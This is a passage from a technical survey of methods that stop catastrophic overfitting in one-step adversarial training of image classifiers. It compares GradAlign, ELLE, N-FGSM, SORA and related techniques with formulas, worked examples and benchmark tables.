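After the collapse, one of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, an edge detector. A simple Laplace filter multiplies a pixel by 4 and subtracts its four neighbours. The result is zero in a uniform area, but the filter amplifies independent pixel noise by a factor of about 4.5. The learned variant and the weights leading out of it kept growing until the end of training, unlike the other three filters.

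The noise matters because of the ReLU that follows. For a network with a single filter, the gradient depends only on which patches of the image switch the ReLU on. If all patches have the same weight, the alignment is

$$\cos=\frac{n_{\text{both}}}{\sqrt{n_{\text{image}}\;n_{\text{shifted}}}}$$

where the three numbers count the patches that are on in both versions of the image, in the original and in the randomly shifted copy. On the original image, the edge detector's output was mostly negative, so few patches were on. After the random shift, nearly half were. For example, suppose 2% of the patches are on at first and 50% afterwards. Even if the first 2% all stay on, the alignment is only 0.02/√(0.02 × 0.5) = 0.2.

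When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the edge detector to zero, the alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, about its value before the collapse. This one filter therefore caused most of the nonlinearity in the small network. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks, so they looked for a remedy that doesn't require finding them.

### GradAlign

FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so changes in the gradient's length make no difference to it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion therefore penalize only changes in direction. Their method, GradAlign, adds this penalty to FGSM training:

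$$\Omega=\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla\ell(x),\,\nabla\ell(x+\eta)\big)\Big],\qquad \text{training objective: }\;\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}})+\lambda\,\Omega$$

Each entry of η is a random number between −ε and ε, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The angle between the FGSM and PGD directions would be a more direct target, but measuring it would require running PGD. The penalized quantity correlated very closely with this angle in all the paper's experiments, so one random point per image can replace the search that LLR uses.

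CURE's penalty, unlike GradAlign's, depends on the size of the gradients. If a network's gradients all shrink by a factor of ten, CURE's penalty falls by a factor of 100, even though the loss is no straighter relative to its slope. GradAlign's penalty stays the same, so a network can't lower it by becoming very confident, which was the problem Ma and colleagues ran into with SOAR. But GradAlign's penalty also does nothing to reduce the gradients, so training relies on the attacked images for that.

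The example loss is one-dimensional, so its gradients point either forwards or backwards, and the cosine is either 1 or −1. The slope changes sign at t = 4, so for a random point between 0 and 8 the penalty is 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. The penalty is zero for the upward bend 0.5 + t + t²/8, because its slope is positive up to t = 8. That loss isn't linear either, but FGSM finds its worst point. In one dimension, GradAlign penalizes only the kind of bend that makes FGSM miss the worst point. With thousands of pixels, an upward bend can also change the gradient's direction, and GradAlign would penalize that too.

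The main drawback is that training took about three times as long as with FGSM alone, because the penalty contains input gradients and the weight update therefore needs double backpropagation.

### What GradAlign adds to FGSM

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the method with PGD-50-10, which takes 50 steps from each of ten random starting points. One of their baselines was FGSM with a random start, which Wong, Rice and Kolter had proposed in 2020 as a remedy for the collapse. It first moves the image to a random point within the budget, then takes a step of 1.25ε and clips the result. These are the averages over five training runs on CIFAR-10:

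| Training | Clean, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 16 | Robust, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.2% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 0.0% |
| FGSM, random start | 84.3% | 45.1% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |
| PGD-2 | 82.2% | 48.4% | 68.7% | 9.9% |
| PGD-2 + GradAlign | 81.2% | 47.8% | 61.4% | 29.8% |
| PGD-10 | 81.9% | 50.0% | 60.3% | 33.2% |

At ε = 8, the case for GradAlign is modest. It was 2.5 points more robust than training with a random start but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy, and two-step PGD (PGD-2) without the penalty did slightly better on both measures. At ε = 16, however, every other one-step method collapsed completely. PGD-2's results varied greatly between runs, and adding GradAlign stabilized them.

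A developer could instead stop training just before the collapse. With early stopping, FGSM with a random start kept 22.2% robust accuracy at ε = 16, so GradAlign's advantage there is about 7 points rather than 29. But early stopping often left networks with much lower clean accuracy, because they had not finished training.

The pattern on SVHN was similar:

| Training | Robust, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 12 |
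|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FGSM + GradAlign | 42.1% | 24.0% |
| PGD-2 | 47.3% | 14.3% |
| PGD-10 | 52.1% | 38.3% |

GradAlign again prevented the collapse, but it trailed PGD-10 by 10 points at ε = 8 and 14 at ε = 12. Its score of 24.0% at ε = 12 is also only 5.5 points above the 18.5% that a classifier would get by always predicting the most common digit.

On ImageNet, the penalty did not improve robust accuracy. Plain FGSM training of a ResNet-50 did not collapse at ε = 2, 4 or 6, and GradAlign's robust accuracy was 0.1 to 0.7 points lower. FGSM with a random start failed at ε = 6, with 0.1% robust accuracy compared with 20.6% for plain FGSM, although the random start had usually delayed the collapse on the smaller datasets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion lacked the resources to repeat the ImageNet runs, so the random start's worse result there may be partly due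 to chance.

Fine-tuning pretrained networks gives similar results. *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025) compares the methods on Caltech256, a dataset of object photographs, at ε = 8. On average, FGSM with GradAlign was exactly as robust as plain FGSM but took 51% longer. The penalty seems useful only where FGSM would otherwise collapse.

Is it important that GradAlign ignores the length of the gradient? Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by adding other penalties to FGSM training, each with its own tuned weight:

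| Penalty added to FGSM | Clean, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 16 | Robust, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gradient length | 77.5% | 46.7% | 56.4% | 13.6% |
| CURE | 80.2% | 47.3% | 62.4% | 25.4% |
| GradAlign | 81.0% | 47.6% | 58.5% | 28.9% |

All three prevented the collapse at ε = 8, and their robustness differed by less than a point. At ε = 16, penalizing the length of the gradient became unreliable, while CURE and GradAlign worked in every run. GradAlign was 3.5 points more robust than CURE but 3.9 points less accurate on clean images, so the two may differ only in how they trade clean accuracy for robustness. Controlling how the gradient changes evidently matters at large budgets, but the evidence that only its direction matters is weaker.

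CURE also did far better combined with FGSM than alone. The combination reached 47.3% robust accuracy here, whereas Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had reported 36.3% for CURE alone, with a ResNet-18 at ε = 8 and under a weaker attack. The training recipes differ, but an 11-point gap is a strong argument for keeping FGSM in training.

### ELLE: linearity from three loss values

Andriushchenko and Flammarion hoped that someone would find a penalty with the same effect but without double backpropagation. Abad Rocamora and colleagues derived one, called ELLE (efficient local linearity enforcement), from the definition of a linear function. A loss is linear within the budget exactly when, for any two points a and b in it and any α between 0 and 1,

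$$\ell\big((1-\alpha)a+\alpha b\big)=(1-\alpha)\,\ell(a)+\alpha\,\ell(b)$$

In words, the loss at any point between a and b lies on the straight line that joins the losses at the two ends. ELLE draws a, b and α at random, calls the point in between c, and penalizes the squared difference between the two sides:

$$E=\big|\ell(c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(a)-\alpha\,\ell(b)\big|^2,\qquad c=(1-\alpha)a+\alpha b$$

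This formula contains no gradient, so updating the weights only requires differentiating three ordinary loss values. This avoids double backpropagation and adds little time to FGSM training, but it uses more memory because every training image needs three extra forward passes.

For a smooth loss, the error measures curvature along the line from a to b. To see this, let v = a − b, so that a = c + αv and b = c − (1 − α)v, and expand the loss around c:

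$$\ell(a)\approx\ell(c)+\alpha\,g^{\top}v+\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

$$\ell(b)\approx\ell(c)-(1-\alpha)\,g^{\top}v+\tfrac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

Multiply the first line by 1 − α and the second by α, then add them. The gradient terms cancel and the curvature terms combine:

$$\ell(c)-(1-\alpha)\,\ell(a)-\alpha\,\ell(b)\;\approx\;-\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\,v^{\top}Hv$$

vᵀHv is the second directional derivative, which measures how sharply the loss bends in the direction v. The formula's error grows with the cube of the distance between a and b. The derivation requires a loss with three derivatives, which a ReLU network doesn't have. But ELLE compares losses at points a finite distance apart, so it still detects kinks between them.

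On the example loss, take the two ends, t = 0 and t = 8, and the midpoint. Both ends have a loss of 0.5, so the straight line between them also has a loss of 0.5 at t = 4. The actual loss there is 2.5. The error is 2 and its square is 4, which matches the formula: with α = ½, a curvature of −0.25 and a distance of 8, it gives ⅛ × 0.25 × 64 = 2. These are the penalties for all four example losses:

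| Loss | GradAlign, average from t = 0 to 8 | ELLE, two ends and midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + t − t²/8 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.5 + t + t²/8 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 + t | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 + 0.02t | 0 | 0 |

ELLE penalizes upward and downward bends equally, although only downward bends mislead FGSM. Its penalty also depends on the scale of the loss. Dividing the loss by 10 everywhere would divide ELLE's penalty by 100 but leave GradAlign's unchanged.

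The ends and the midpoint are the most revealing choice of points. If a, b and α are random, the average penalty on the first loss is only 0.14, because the points are often close together. In a real network, most random directions are also much flatter than the direction of an attack. Both effects keep the penalty small, which explains why the best weights λ, between 4,000 and 20,000, are so large. Judging by published plots for training at ε = 8, the squared error usually stayed below 0.0003, so even a weight of 4,000 adds only about 1 to the loss.

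### The algorithm and its adaptive version

For each batch, ELLE training goes through these steps:

1. Compute the FGSM image from the input gradient.
2. Draw two random points a and b within the budget and a random α, and compute c.
3. Compute the squared error E from the losses at a, b and c.
4. Update the weights to reduce the loss at the FGSM image plus λE.

Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried using two triples of points per image, fixing α at one half, and searching for the α with the largest error. Each change only multiplied the measured error by a roughly constant factor, so they kept a single random triple. Reusing the FGSM image as one of the triple's two endpoints saved a forward pass and also prevented the collapse, but they constructed a nonlinear function for which this version of the penalty is zero.

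They also noticed that FGSM training doesn't need the penalty all the time. During the first 15 epochs at ε = 8, plain FGSM had about ten times the linearity error of ELLE but had not collapsed. The adaptive version, ELLE-A, therefore starts with λ = 0 and records every past error. If the current error is more than two standard deviations above the mean of past errors, λ jumps to its maximum. Otherwise λ shrinks by 1% per batch, halving about every 69 batches. The jumps came more often at larger ε. In a 30-epoch run at ε = 8, ELLE-A ended with higher robust accuracy than ELLE.

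ELLE-A can work only if the linearity error rises early enough for it to respond before training collapses. Teymourian and colleagues found that ELLE's measure reacted later than gradient alignment when an FGSM run collapsed. ELLE-A collapsed at some perturbation budgets when its maximum weight was too low (1,000 on CIFAR-10 or 5,000 on SVHN). It didn't collapse with higher weights, so tuning seems to be enough to compensate for the late signal.

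### Larger budgets and longer training

Abad Rocamora and colleagues use the term delayed catastrophic overfitting for when a method is stable at one budget but collapses at a larger one, or is stable in a short training run but collapses in a longer one. To test for it, they used budgets of up to 26 on CIFAR-10 and training schedules of 30 and 200 epochs. The main competitor was N-FGSM, which adds more random noise before the FGSM step and doesn't clip the result.

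With the short schedule, N-FGSM was stable on CIFAR-10 but collapsed on CIFAR-100 at ε above 18. With the long one, it collapsed on CIFAR-10 from ε = 18 upwards and on SVHN from ε = 8 upwards. ELLE did not collapse in any of these settings, and N-FGSM was also stable when combined with ELLE-A. At ε = 18 on CIFAR-10, N-FGSM alone collapsed around epoch 30 with one 200-epoch learning-rate schedule and around epoch 150 with another.

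They repeated the long schedule with a larger network, WideResNet-28-10. These are the robust accuracies under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10:

| Budget | N-FGSM | ELLE |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 8 | 41.9% | 39.4% |
| ε = 16 | 13.8% | 18.8% |
| ε = 26 | 0.0% | 14.3% |

ELLE was more robust than N-FGSM at the two larger budgets and less robust at the standard one, where N-FGSM didn't collapse. The penalty therefore prevents collapse but lowers robustness by a few points when training would have been stable without it. In runs of 1,000 epochs at budgets of 18, 22 and 26, N-FGSM repeatedly lost and regained its robustness within a few epochs, while ELLE showed only the slower decline of robust overfitting.

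It is less clear how often developers need this protection. At ε = 26, even PGD-10 training left a ResNet-18 with only 35% clean accuracy. Perturbations this large are clearly visible, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues checked nine random CIFAR-10 images and found none in which the perturbation clearly changed what a person would recognize. The collapse of N-FGSM on SVHN at ε = 8 is more worrying because developers do use that budget.

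GradAlign proved less reliable than its first tests had suggested. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had trained with it without a collapse for 200 epochs at ε = 8 and for 30 epochs at ε = 32. But when Abad Rocamora and colleagues used a different 200-epoch schedule and GradAlign's default weights, training collapsed at ε = 8 and ε = 16. At ε = 24 and ε = 26, the final network did no better than random guessing.

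The difficulty with GradAlign seems to be choosing λ. At ε = 16, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that any λ between 0.25 and 4 gave close to the best result. At ε = 26, Abad Rocamora and colleagues tried seven values from 0.25 to 16, and only λ = 1 avoided both a collapse and a constant output. It reached 15.9% under PGD-20, compared with 17.8% for ELLE. With λ = 8, the network gave nearly the same output for every image. A constant function is perfectly linear, so the penalty should have fallen to zero, as ELLE's error did, but GradAlign's rose towards 1. When gradients are almost zero, their directions are mostly noise, so a penalty based only on direction is meaningless.

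ELLE's penalty weight needs tuning too. On CIFAR-10, weights of 100 and 1,000 were too low to prevent a collapse at every budget, and 100,000 reduced robustness at small budgets. But a wide range in between worked, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues reused their CIFAR-10 weight for CIFAR-100 without a new search.

On ImageNet, the benefit again depended on whether FGSM collapsed. At ε = 2, FGSM didn't collapse, and ELLE-A's robust accuracy under PGD-50-10 was 41.5%, about a point below plain FGSM's. At ε = 8, FGSM collapsed to 5.2%, while ELLE-A reached 12.4%, N-FGSM 13.3% and the two combined 14.6%. The differences among the last three are about as large as the variation between runs, and the combination's clean accuracy was 5 points lower than N-FGSM's.

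### Why the attack has to stay

GradAlign and ELLE mostly don't work without FGSM, which suggests that linearity alone is not enough. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion applied GradAlign while training on unaltered images, robustness did not improve significantly. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained a network on SVHN with ELLE but no attack, and it kept 5.1% accuracy under PGD-20 at ε = 12. When training also included the attack, accuracy was 32.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gap is very large.

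CURE had reached 28.4% on SVHN at the same budget without training on the loss of attacked images. The likely reason is that CURE measures the loss along the FGSM direction, whereas GradAlign and ELLE measure it at random points, where the prediction error is much smaller. Their penalties can therefore stay low while the network's loss still bends sharply in the few directions an attacker would choose. The argument that a straight cross-entropy loss can't rise by more than its starting value fails in those directions.

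Random points are enough to prevent the collapse, however, because the collapse bends the loss in random directions as well. The fall in gradient alignment from 0.95 to 0.05 measures this bending. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that moving GradAlign's second point from a random position to the FGSM image made little difference as long as training included the attack. The FGSM direction did help CURE when it was used without the attack. This is good evidence that the attack makes the network robust and that a low-compute penalty at random points keeps the attack working.

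### Other penalties for one-step training

Li and Yu (2022), in *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization*, proposed SEAT, which penalizes the same prediction error as LLR but measures it at the image produced by a one-step attack, avoiding the longer search. The attack starts at a random point and takes a step intended to both reduce the correct class's lead in score and increase the prediction error. On the example loss, the error at the FGSM point is 8, so SEAT's weight of 0.5 would add 4 to the training loss. SEAT can also use flooding, which keeps the loss on attacked images from falling below a chosen level, to limit overfitting.

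At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, SEAT had 49.6% robust accuracy under PGD-50-10, or 50.9% with flooding, compared with 46.8% for GradAlign. Li and Yu say that SEAT matches ten-step adversarial training. Their own seven-step baseline reached only 43.9%, but SEAT's result with flooding is also at least as high as the 50.0% that Andriushchenko and Flammarion got from PGD-10 training. Under AutoAttack, SEAT without flooding leads GradAlign by only 0.2 points. SEAT's training attack may therefore be too similar to PGD-50-10 for the PGD figures to settle the comparison.

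A more recent penalty limits how much the class scores change instead of how much the loss bends. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, start from the fact that cross-entropy always curves upwards as a function of the scores, with a largest curvature of at most ½. If an attack changes the scores by Δ, the loss on the attacked image is therefore at most

$$\ell(x)+\Delta^{\top}(p-y)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|^2$$

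Here p is the vector of class probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The middle term is the first-order change in the loss, and the last term bounds the rest of the change. For example, suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and the attack lowers that class's score by 1 and raises the other's by 1. The bound is 0.11 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.81, while the actual loss is 0.60.

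You and Lee train on this bound in place of the usual loss at the attacked image. Computing p − y needs no backward pass, so the method avoids double backpropagation. They found that it made existing one-step methods more robust and their loss surfaces smoother. The last term is zero only if the attack leaves the scores unchanged, so it would penalize a loss that is steep but linear, which GradAlign and ELLE do not. The term therefore penalizes sensitivity, and the smoother loss is a side effect. Because the bound tends to be too pessimistic late in training, one version of the method gradually shifts the weight back to the ordinary adversarial loss.

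Teymourian and colleagues drop the penalty altogether. They estimate curvature from gradients that one-step training already computes, and shorten the attack's step when the curvature is too high. They also tested existing methods on medical images with fine textures, where many one-step methods that work on CIFAR-10 lost much of their robustness. ELLE was one of the few that stayed robust, but it needed considerably more memory or computation than the fastest methods.

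## The case for stabilizing one-step training without a linearity penalty

A collapsed network has a low training loss only because every FGSM attack lands at the same distance from the original image. On the example loss, 0.5 + t − t²/8, a step of 8 ends at a loss of 0.5, but a step of 7 ends at 1.4 and fools the model. Several groups therefore vary where the attack starts, how far it moves, or both, instead of regularizing the loss surface.

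### Starting from a random point

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, made the simplest change. They start FGSM from a random point within the budget and clip the result. Tramèr and colleagues had already tried a random first step, but a more restricted one, and their networks did not withstand strong PGD attacks. These are the results of Wong and colleagues on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, under PGD-50-10:

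| Starting point | Step size | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image itself | 8 | 85.2% | 0.0% |
| The previous batch's perturbation | 8 | 86.0% | 42.4% |
| Random | 8 | 85.3% | 44.0% |
| Random | 10 | 83.8% | 46.1% |
| Random | 16 | 86.1% | 0.0% |

The abstract describes this training as equal in effectiveness to PGD training. That is true when the comparison is with the 45.8% robust accuracy that Mądry and colleagues had published, but seven-step PGD training reached 50.7% with the new, faster recipe. The random start also works only within a narrow range. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest budget at which FGSM training worked on CIFAR-10 from ε = 6 to ε = 9, and that robust accuracy was zero at ε = 10.

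Wong and colleagues suspected that the random start helps by making the attacks more varied. Plain FGSM changes every pixel by exactly +ε or −ε, so the network trains only on the corners of the permitted region and may overfit to them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 and moving every attacked image to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 training. Training on corners is therefore harmless if the corners are well chosen, though variety could still help when the attack has only one step.

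### The length of the perturbation

Their own explanation is that the random start shortens the perturbation. Their Lemma 1 states that for an image with d pixel values and a step size α between 0 and 2ε,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\sqrt d\,\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}$$

The expression under the second root is the average squared change of one pixel. If the pixel's gradient is positive wherever the attack starts, its change starts at a random value η between −ε and ε and ends at η + α, or at ε if clipping stops it there. Averaging the square of the final change over all η gives the expression.

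Plain FGSM changes every pixel by 8 when ε = 8. With a random start and the recommended step of 10, the root-mean-square change is 7.1. With a step of 16, every pixel reaches the edge of the budget wherever it started, so the root-mean-square change is 8, the same as for plain FGSM. This fits the table, where training with a step of 16 collapsed.

A shorter perturbation helps because the error of the linear prediction grows with the square of the length. If this is the whole effect, plain FGSM with a step of 7 should do as well as the random start with a step of 10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared them on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, stopping each run early and averaging over five:

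| Training attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, step 8 | 36.35% |
| FGSM, step 7 | 45.35% |
| Random start, step 10 | 45.60% |

The last two differ by less than the variation between runs, so the randomness itself added no measurable benefit at this budget. But shortening the step is a limited remedy, because larger budgets require shortening it more to stay where the loss is nearly linear, and the network then trains on attacks much weaker than those it will face.

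### N-FGSM: more noise and no clipping

If long perturbations cause the collapse, adding more noise should make it worse. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, found the opposite. Their method, N-FGSM, goes through these steps for each image:

1. Add an independent random number between −2ε and 2ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the input gradient at the noisy image.
3. Move every pixel value by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign.
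4. Train on the result without clipping it back to the budget.

At ε = 8, a pixel can therefore change by as much as 24. De Jorge and colleagues justify this by treating the noise as data augmentation, like cropping or mirroring the training images. On this view, the attack should be centered on the noisy image, so there is no reason to clip around the original. When they did clip, robust accuracy fell as the noise grew, because clipping cancels part of the FGSM step and leaves a perturbation that is mostly noise. Noise alone gives little protection except at very small perturbation budgets.

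They also proved that the average squared length of an N-FGSM perturbation is 7/3 times that of plain FGSM, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 12.2 per pixel at ε = 8. Even if we leave out the noise, on the grounds that the linear prediction only has to hold from the noisy image onwards, the remaining step is still 8 for every pixel, the same as in plain FGSM, which collapses. Length therefore can't explain why N-FGSM works, though it may well explain why the random start of Wong and colleagues does, since clipping there cuts the average step from 10 to about 6.9.

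De Jorge and colleagues varied the noise and the step size separately at ε = 8. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50-10:

| Noise per pixel | Step 6 | Step 8 | Step 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to ±4 | 44.1% | 47.9% | 0.0% |
| up to ±8 | 44.4% | 48.2% | 49.7% |
| up to ±16 | 44.4% | 48.1% | 49.8% |

The amount of noise determined how large the step could be before training collapsed, but it hardly affected robustness as long as training was stable. With noise of ±8, training collapsed at a step of 12. Larger steps made the networks more robust but reduced clean accuracy, which fell from 84.5% to 76.5% between steps of 6 and 10 at the highest noise level. Gaussian noise of the same strength worked equally well, so the exact distribution doesn't seem to matter.

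De Jorge and colleagues compared the method with GradAlign on a ResNet-18 variant trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean, ε = 8 | Robust, ε = 8 | Clean, ε = 12 | Robust, ε = 12 | Clean, ε = 16 | Robust, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 84.1% | 46.1% | 65.2% | 0.0% | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| GradAlign | 81.9% | 48.1% | 73.3% | 34.5% | 61.3% | 26.6% |
| N-FGSM | 80.6% | 48.1% | 71.5% | 36.4% | 63.2% | 27.7% |
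| PGD-10 | 80.7% | 51.3% | 71.2% | 39.9% | 62.1% | 32.2% |

"Make Some Noise" concludes that N-FGSM matches or surpasses GradAlign at about a third of the computation. This is right for robust accuracy, but GradAlign was 1 to 2 points more accurate on clean images at ε = 8 and ε = 12, so there the two methods mostly strike a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. Both were well behind PGD-10 at ε = 16.

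The stronger argument for N-FGSM is that it needed less tuning than GradAlign. The default noise worked in every experiment with this network except one on SVHN. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, de Jorge and colleagues had to double the noise for CIFAR-10 at ε = 16 and shorten the step for SVHN at ε = 10 and 12. They had to change GradAlign's weight with ε and the dataset, and for the WideResNet on SVHN they found no setting that worked well at ε = 6 or above.

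On ImageNet, FGSM training collapsed to 0.1% robust accuracy at ε = 6, while training with a random start reached 16.5% and N-FGSM reached 17.1%. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had found the reverse at the same ε, which supports the suspicion that chance decided their results. The N-FGSM result at ε = 6 also does not isolate the effect of the noise, because de Jorge and colleagues used a step size of only 4. They had also adjusted the learning rate, which helped N-FGSM but not the other two methods.

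Although N-FGSM has no linearity penalty, its networks had a nearly linear loss surface at the end of training, much like GradAlign's. De Jorge and colleagues suggest that strong noise regularizes the loss implicitly. N-FGSM therefore shows that developers don't have to penalize nonlinearity, but it doesn't show that linearity is unimportant. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) reports experiments with a simple network in which high local linearity appeared to be sufficient, but not necessary, to prevent the collapse.

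### Attacks that lower the loss

An attack meant to raise the loss can lower it if the network's loss is strongly curved. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) call an attacked image abnormal if its loss is lower than at the random point where the FGSM step began. In the example loss, if the random start moves the image to t = 1, the loss there is 1.375. A step of 8, clipped to the budget, ends at t = 8, where the loss is 0.5, so this attacked image is abnormal.

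Lin and colleagues counted such images while training with a random start at ε = 16. A few were present before the collapse, and the loss surface was less linear around them than around other images. Their number rose 19-fold in the epoch of the collapse, and one epoch later it was about 66 times its level before the collapse. Robust accuracy fell from its peak to nearly zero within 18 batches.

Lin and colleagues describe a vicious circle in which training on abnormal images distorts the network further, and the distorted network produces more of them. Two observations support this. The attack's effect on class scores grew sharply for abnormal images one epoch before it did for normal ones, and leaving abnormal images out of training delayed the collapse. Leaving them out did not prevent the collapse because, they explain, it does not push the network to become smoother.

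They therefore add a penalty to training. If n of the m images in a batch are abnormal, it is

$$\lambda_1\,\frac nm\,\Big[\lambda_2\,D+\lambda_3\max\big(S_{\text{abnormal}}-S_{\text{normal}},\,0\big)\Big]$$

D is the average drop in loss that the attack causes on the abnormal images. S is the average squared change that the attack causes in the class scores, computed separately for abnormal and normal images. A tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change the count n, so the factor n/m only scales the penalty, and the gradient comes from the terms in brackets. One-step training already makes the passes needed to compute all of these quantities.

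This method is a borderline case for this section because it adds a penalty, though on failed attacks rather than on nonlinearity. It does not penalize an upward bend in the loss or add anything for a batch without abnormal images, so it is harmless when training is stable. When Teymourian and colleagues added it to N-FGSM on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under PGD-10 was 48.6%, compared with 48.7% without it.

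The drawback is that it reacts late. In an FGSM run that Teymourian and colleagues monitored batch by batch, the share of abnormal images rose only after accuracy under FGSM and PGD had diverged. They also tried nine stronger settings on PathMNIST, a set of microscope images of colorectal tissue in nine classes. Three gave 32.6% robust accuracy, and the other six produced networks that each gave every image the same label.

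### SORA: choosing the step from the curvature

The most recent of these methods is SORA (second-order adaptive), which Teymourian and colleagues presented at ICML 2026. It is unrelated to SOAR, the penalty of Ma and colleagues.

They start by observing that a collapsed network resists FGSM steps of some lengths but not others, which they call epsilon overfitting. The same happens with steps in the opposite direction, which would lower the loss if the network were linear. For example, accuracy was high at a step of −2 and low at −6. When the network was trained with a larger perturbation budget, accuracy peaked at longer steps. In plots for CIFAR-10 and two medical datasets, the loss always had a bump near the image and flattened out further along the FGSM direction.

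To detect this bending, they compare two gradients. One is the gradient g from which the attack gets its direction. The other, g′, is the gradient at the attacked image. Training already runs a backward pass there to update the weights, and extending it by one layer to the pixels gives g′ at almost no cost. The cosine of the angle between the two is their alignment measure, PertAlign. For a short step α in the direction p = sign(g),

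$$1-\text{PertAlign}\;\approx\;\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\frac{\big\|(Hp)_{\perp g}\big\|^2}{\|g\|^2}$$

where the subscript means the part of Hp at right angles to g. PertAlign therefore falls when the gradient turns, not when it merely grows or shrinks.

Like SORA, CURE compares the gradients at the start and end of a move in the FGSM direction, but CURE penalizes their difference, while SORA only measures it. Teymourian and colleagues argue that a penalty constrains the network more than necessary and lowers clean accuracy. GradAlign uses a random point instead of the attacked image. Curvature is usually lower at the random point, so in Teymourian and colleagues' runs GradAlign was usually higher than PertAlign, until a collapse brought both close to zero.

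The step size comes from a quadratic approximation of the loss along the FGSM direction:

$$\ell(x+\alpha p)\approx\ell(x)+\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{\top}Hp$$

If the loss bends downwards, it peaks where the derivative with respect to α is zero, at α* = −‖g‖₁/(pᵀHp). The curvature pᵀHp is unknown, but for a quadratic loss g′ = g + αHp, so

$$p^{\top}Hp=\frac{p^{\top}g'-\|g\|_1}{\alpha},\qquad \alpha^*=\frac{\alpha}{1-r},\qquad r=\frac{p^{\top}g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

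The ratio r is the slope at the end of the step divided by the slope at the start. On the example loss, the slope is 1 at the image and −1 at t = 8, so r = −1 and α* = 8/(1 − (−1)) = 4, where the loss peaks. A trial step of 2 gives r = 0.5 and the same answer, 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4. If r is 1 or more, the loss is straight or bends upwards, and the best step is the longest one allowed.

Training applies this formula with a delay of one batch:

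1. Move each image to a random point within the budget and compute g.
2. Draw a separate step size for every pixel value between 0 and the current α*, and move it that far in the direction of the gradient's sign. Clip only to the valid brightness range.
3. Update the weights on the attacked images and keep g′ from the same backward pass.
4. Compute r and mix it into a running average with a weight of 5%.
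5. Set α* for the next batch to 0.02/(1 − r), but at most 2ε.

The same α* is thus used for all images. Teymourian and colleagues defend this by noting that the collapse affects the whole dataset at once. The fixed numerator of 0.02, about 5 in units of 1/255, replaces the step actually taken, so the result is no longer the exact peak. For r = −1, it is 2.6 instead of 4. The pixels would then move by 1.3 on average, which is still enough to fool the model in the example. At ε = 8, α* stays at its maximum of 16 until the slope at the attacked image has fallen to about 68% of its starting value.

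On CIFAR-10 it almost never fell that far, so apart from a few early batches, SORA used the maximum and the adaptive part had no effect. Without that part, SORA is close to N-FGSM, because a random step between 0 and 16 is the same as a step of 8 plus noise of up to ±8, and the random start adds another ±8. SORA reached 79.9% clean accuracy and 48.6% robust accuracy under PGD-10, close to N-FGSM's 79.1% and 48.7%. At ε = 16, SORA's clean accuracy was 6.5 points higher than N-FGSM's and its robust accuracy was 2.1 points lower.

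PathMNIST is a better test of the adaptive step, because SORA kept readjusting it there. Teymourian and colleagues removed or changed one component at a time:

| Version of SORA | Clean | FGSM | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 84.7% | 57.5% | 45.6% |
| No random step sizes per pixel | 85.7% | 58.9% | 45.4% |
| Step size clamped | 86.8% | 52.0% | 34.1% |
| No adaptive step size | 89.9% | 28.3% | 17.2% |

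Without the adaptive step, robust accuracy fell by 28 points, which is good evidence that measuring the curvature helps on this dataset. The random step sizes made almost no difference, even though variety in the attack is central to the theory of epsilon overfitting. This is probably because independent random numbers for 2,352 pixel values nearly cancel out. Individual pixels move by very different amounts, but the whole perturbation moves almost the same distance along the FGSM direction every time. The noise in N-FGSM cancels out in the same way, so it can vary the perturbation's direction but hardly changes that distance.

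### The reply from the penalty's side

Supporters of a penalty can point out that N-FGSM only postpones the collapse. In Abad Rocamora and colleagues' 200-epoch runs, N-FGSM failed at larger perturbation budgets unless they added ELLE-A.

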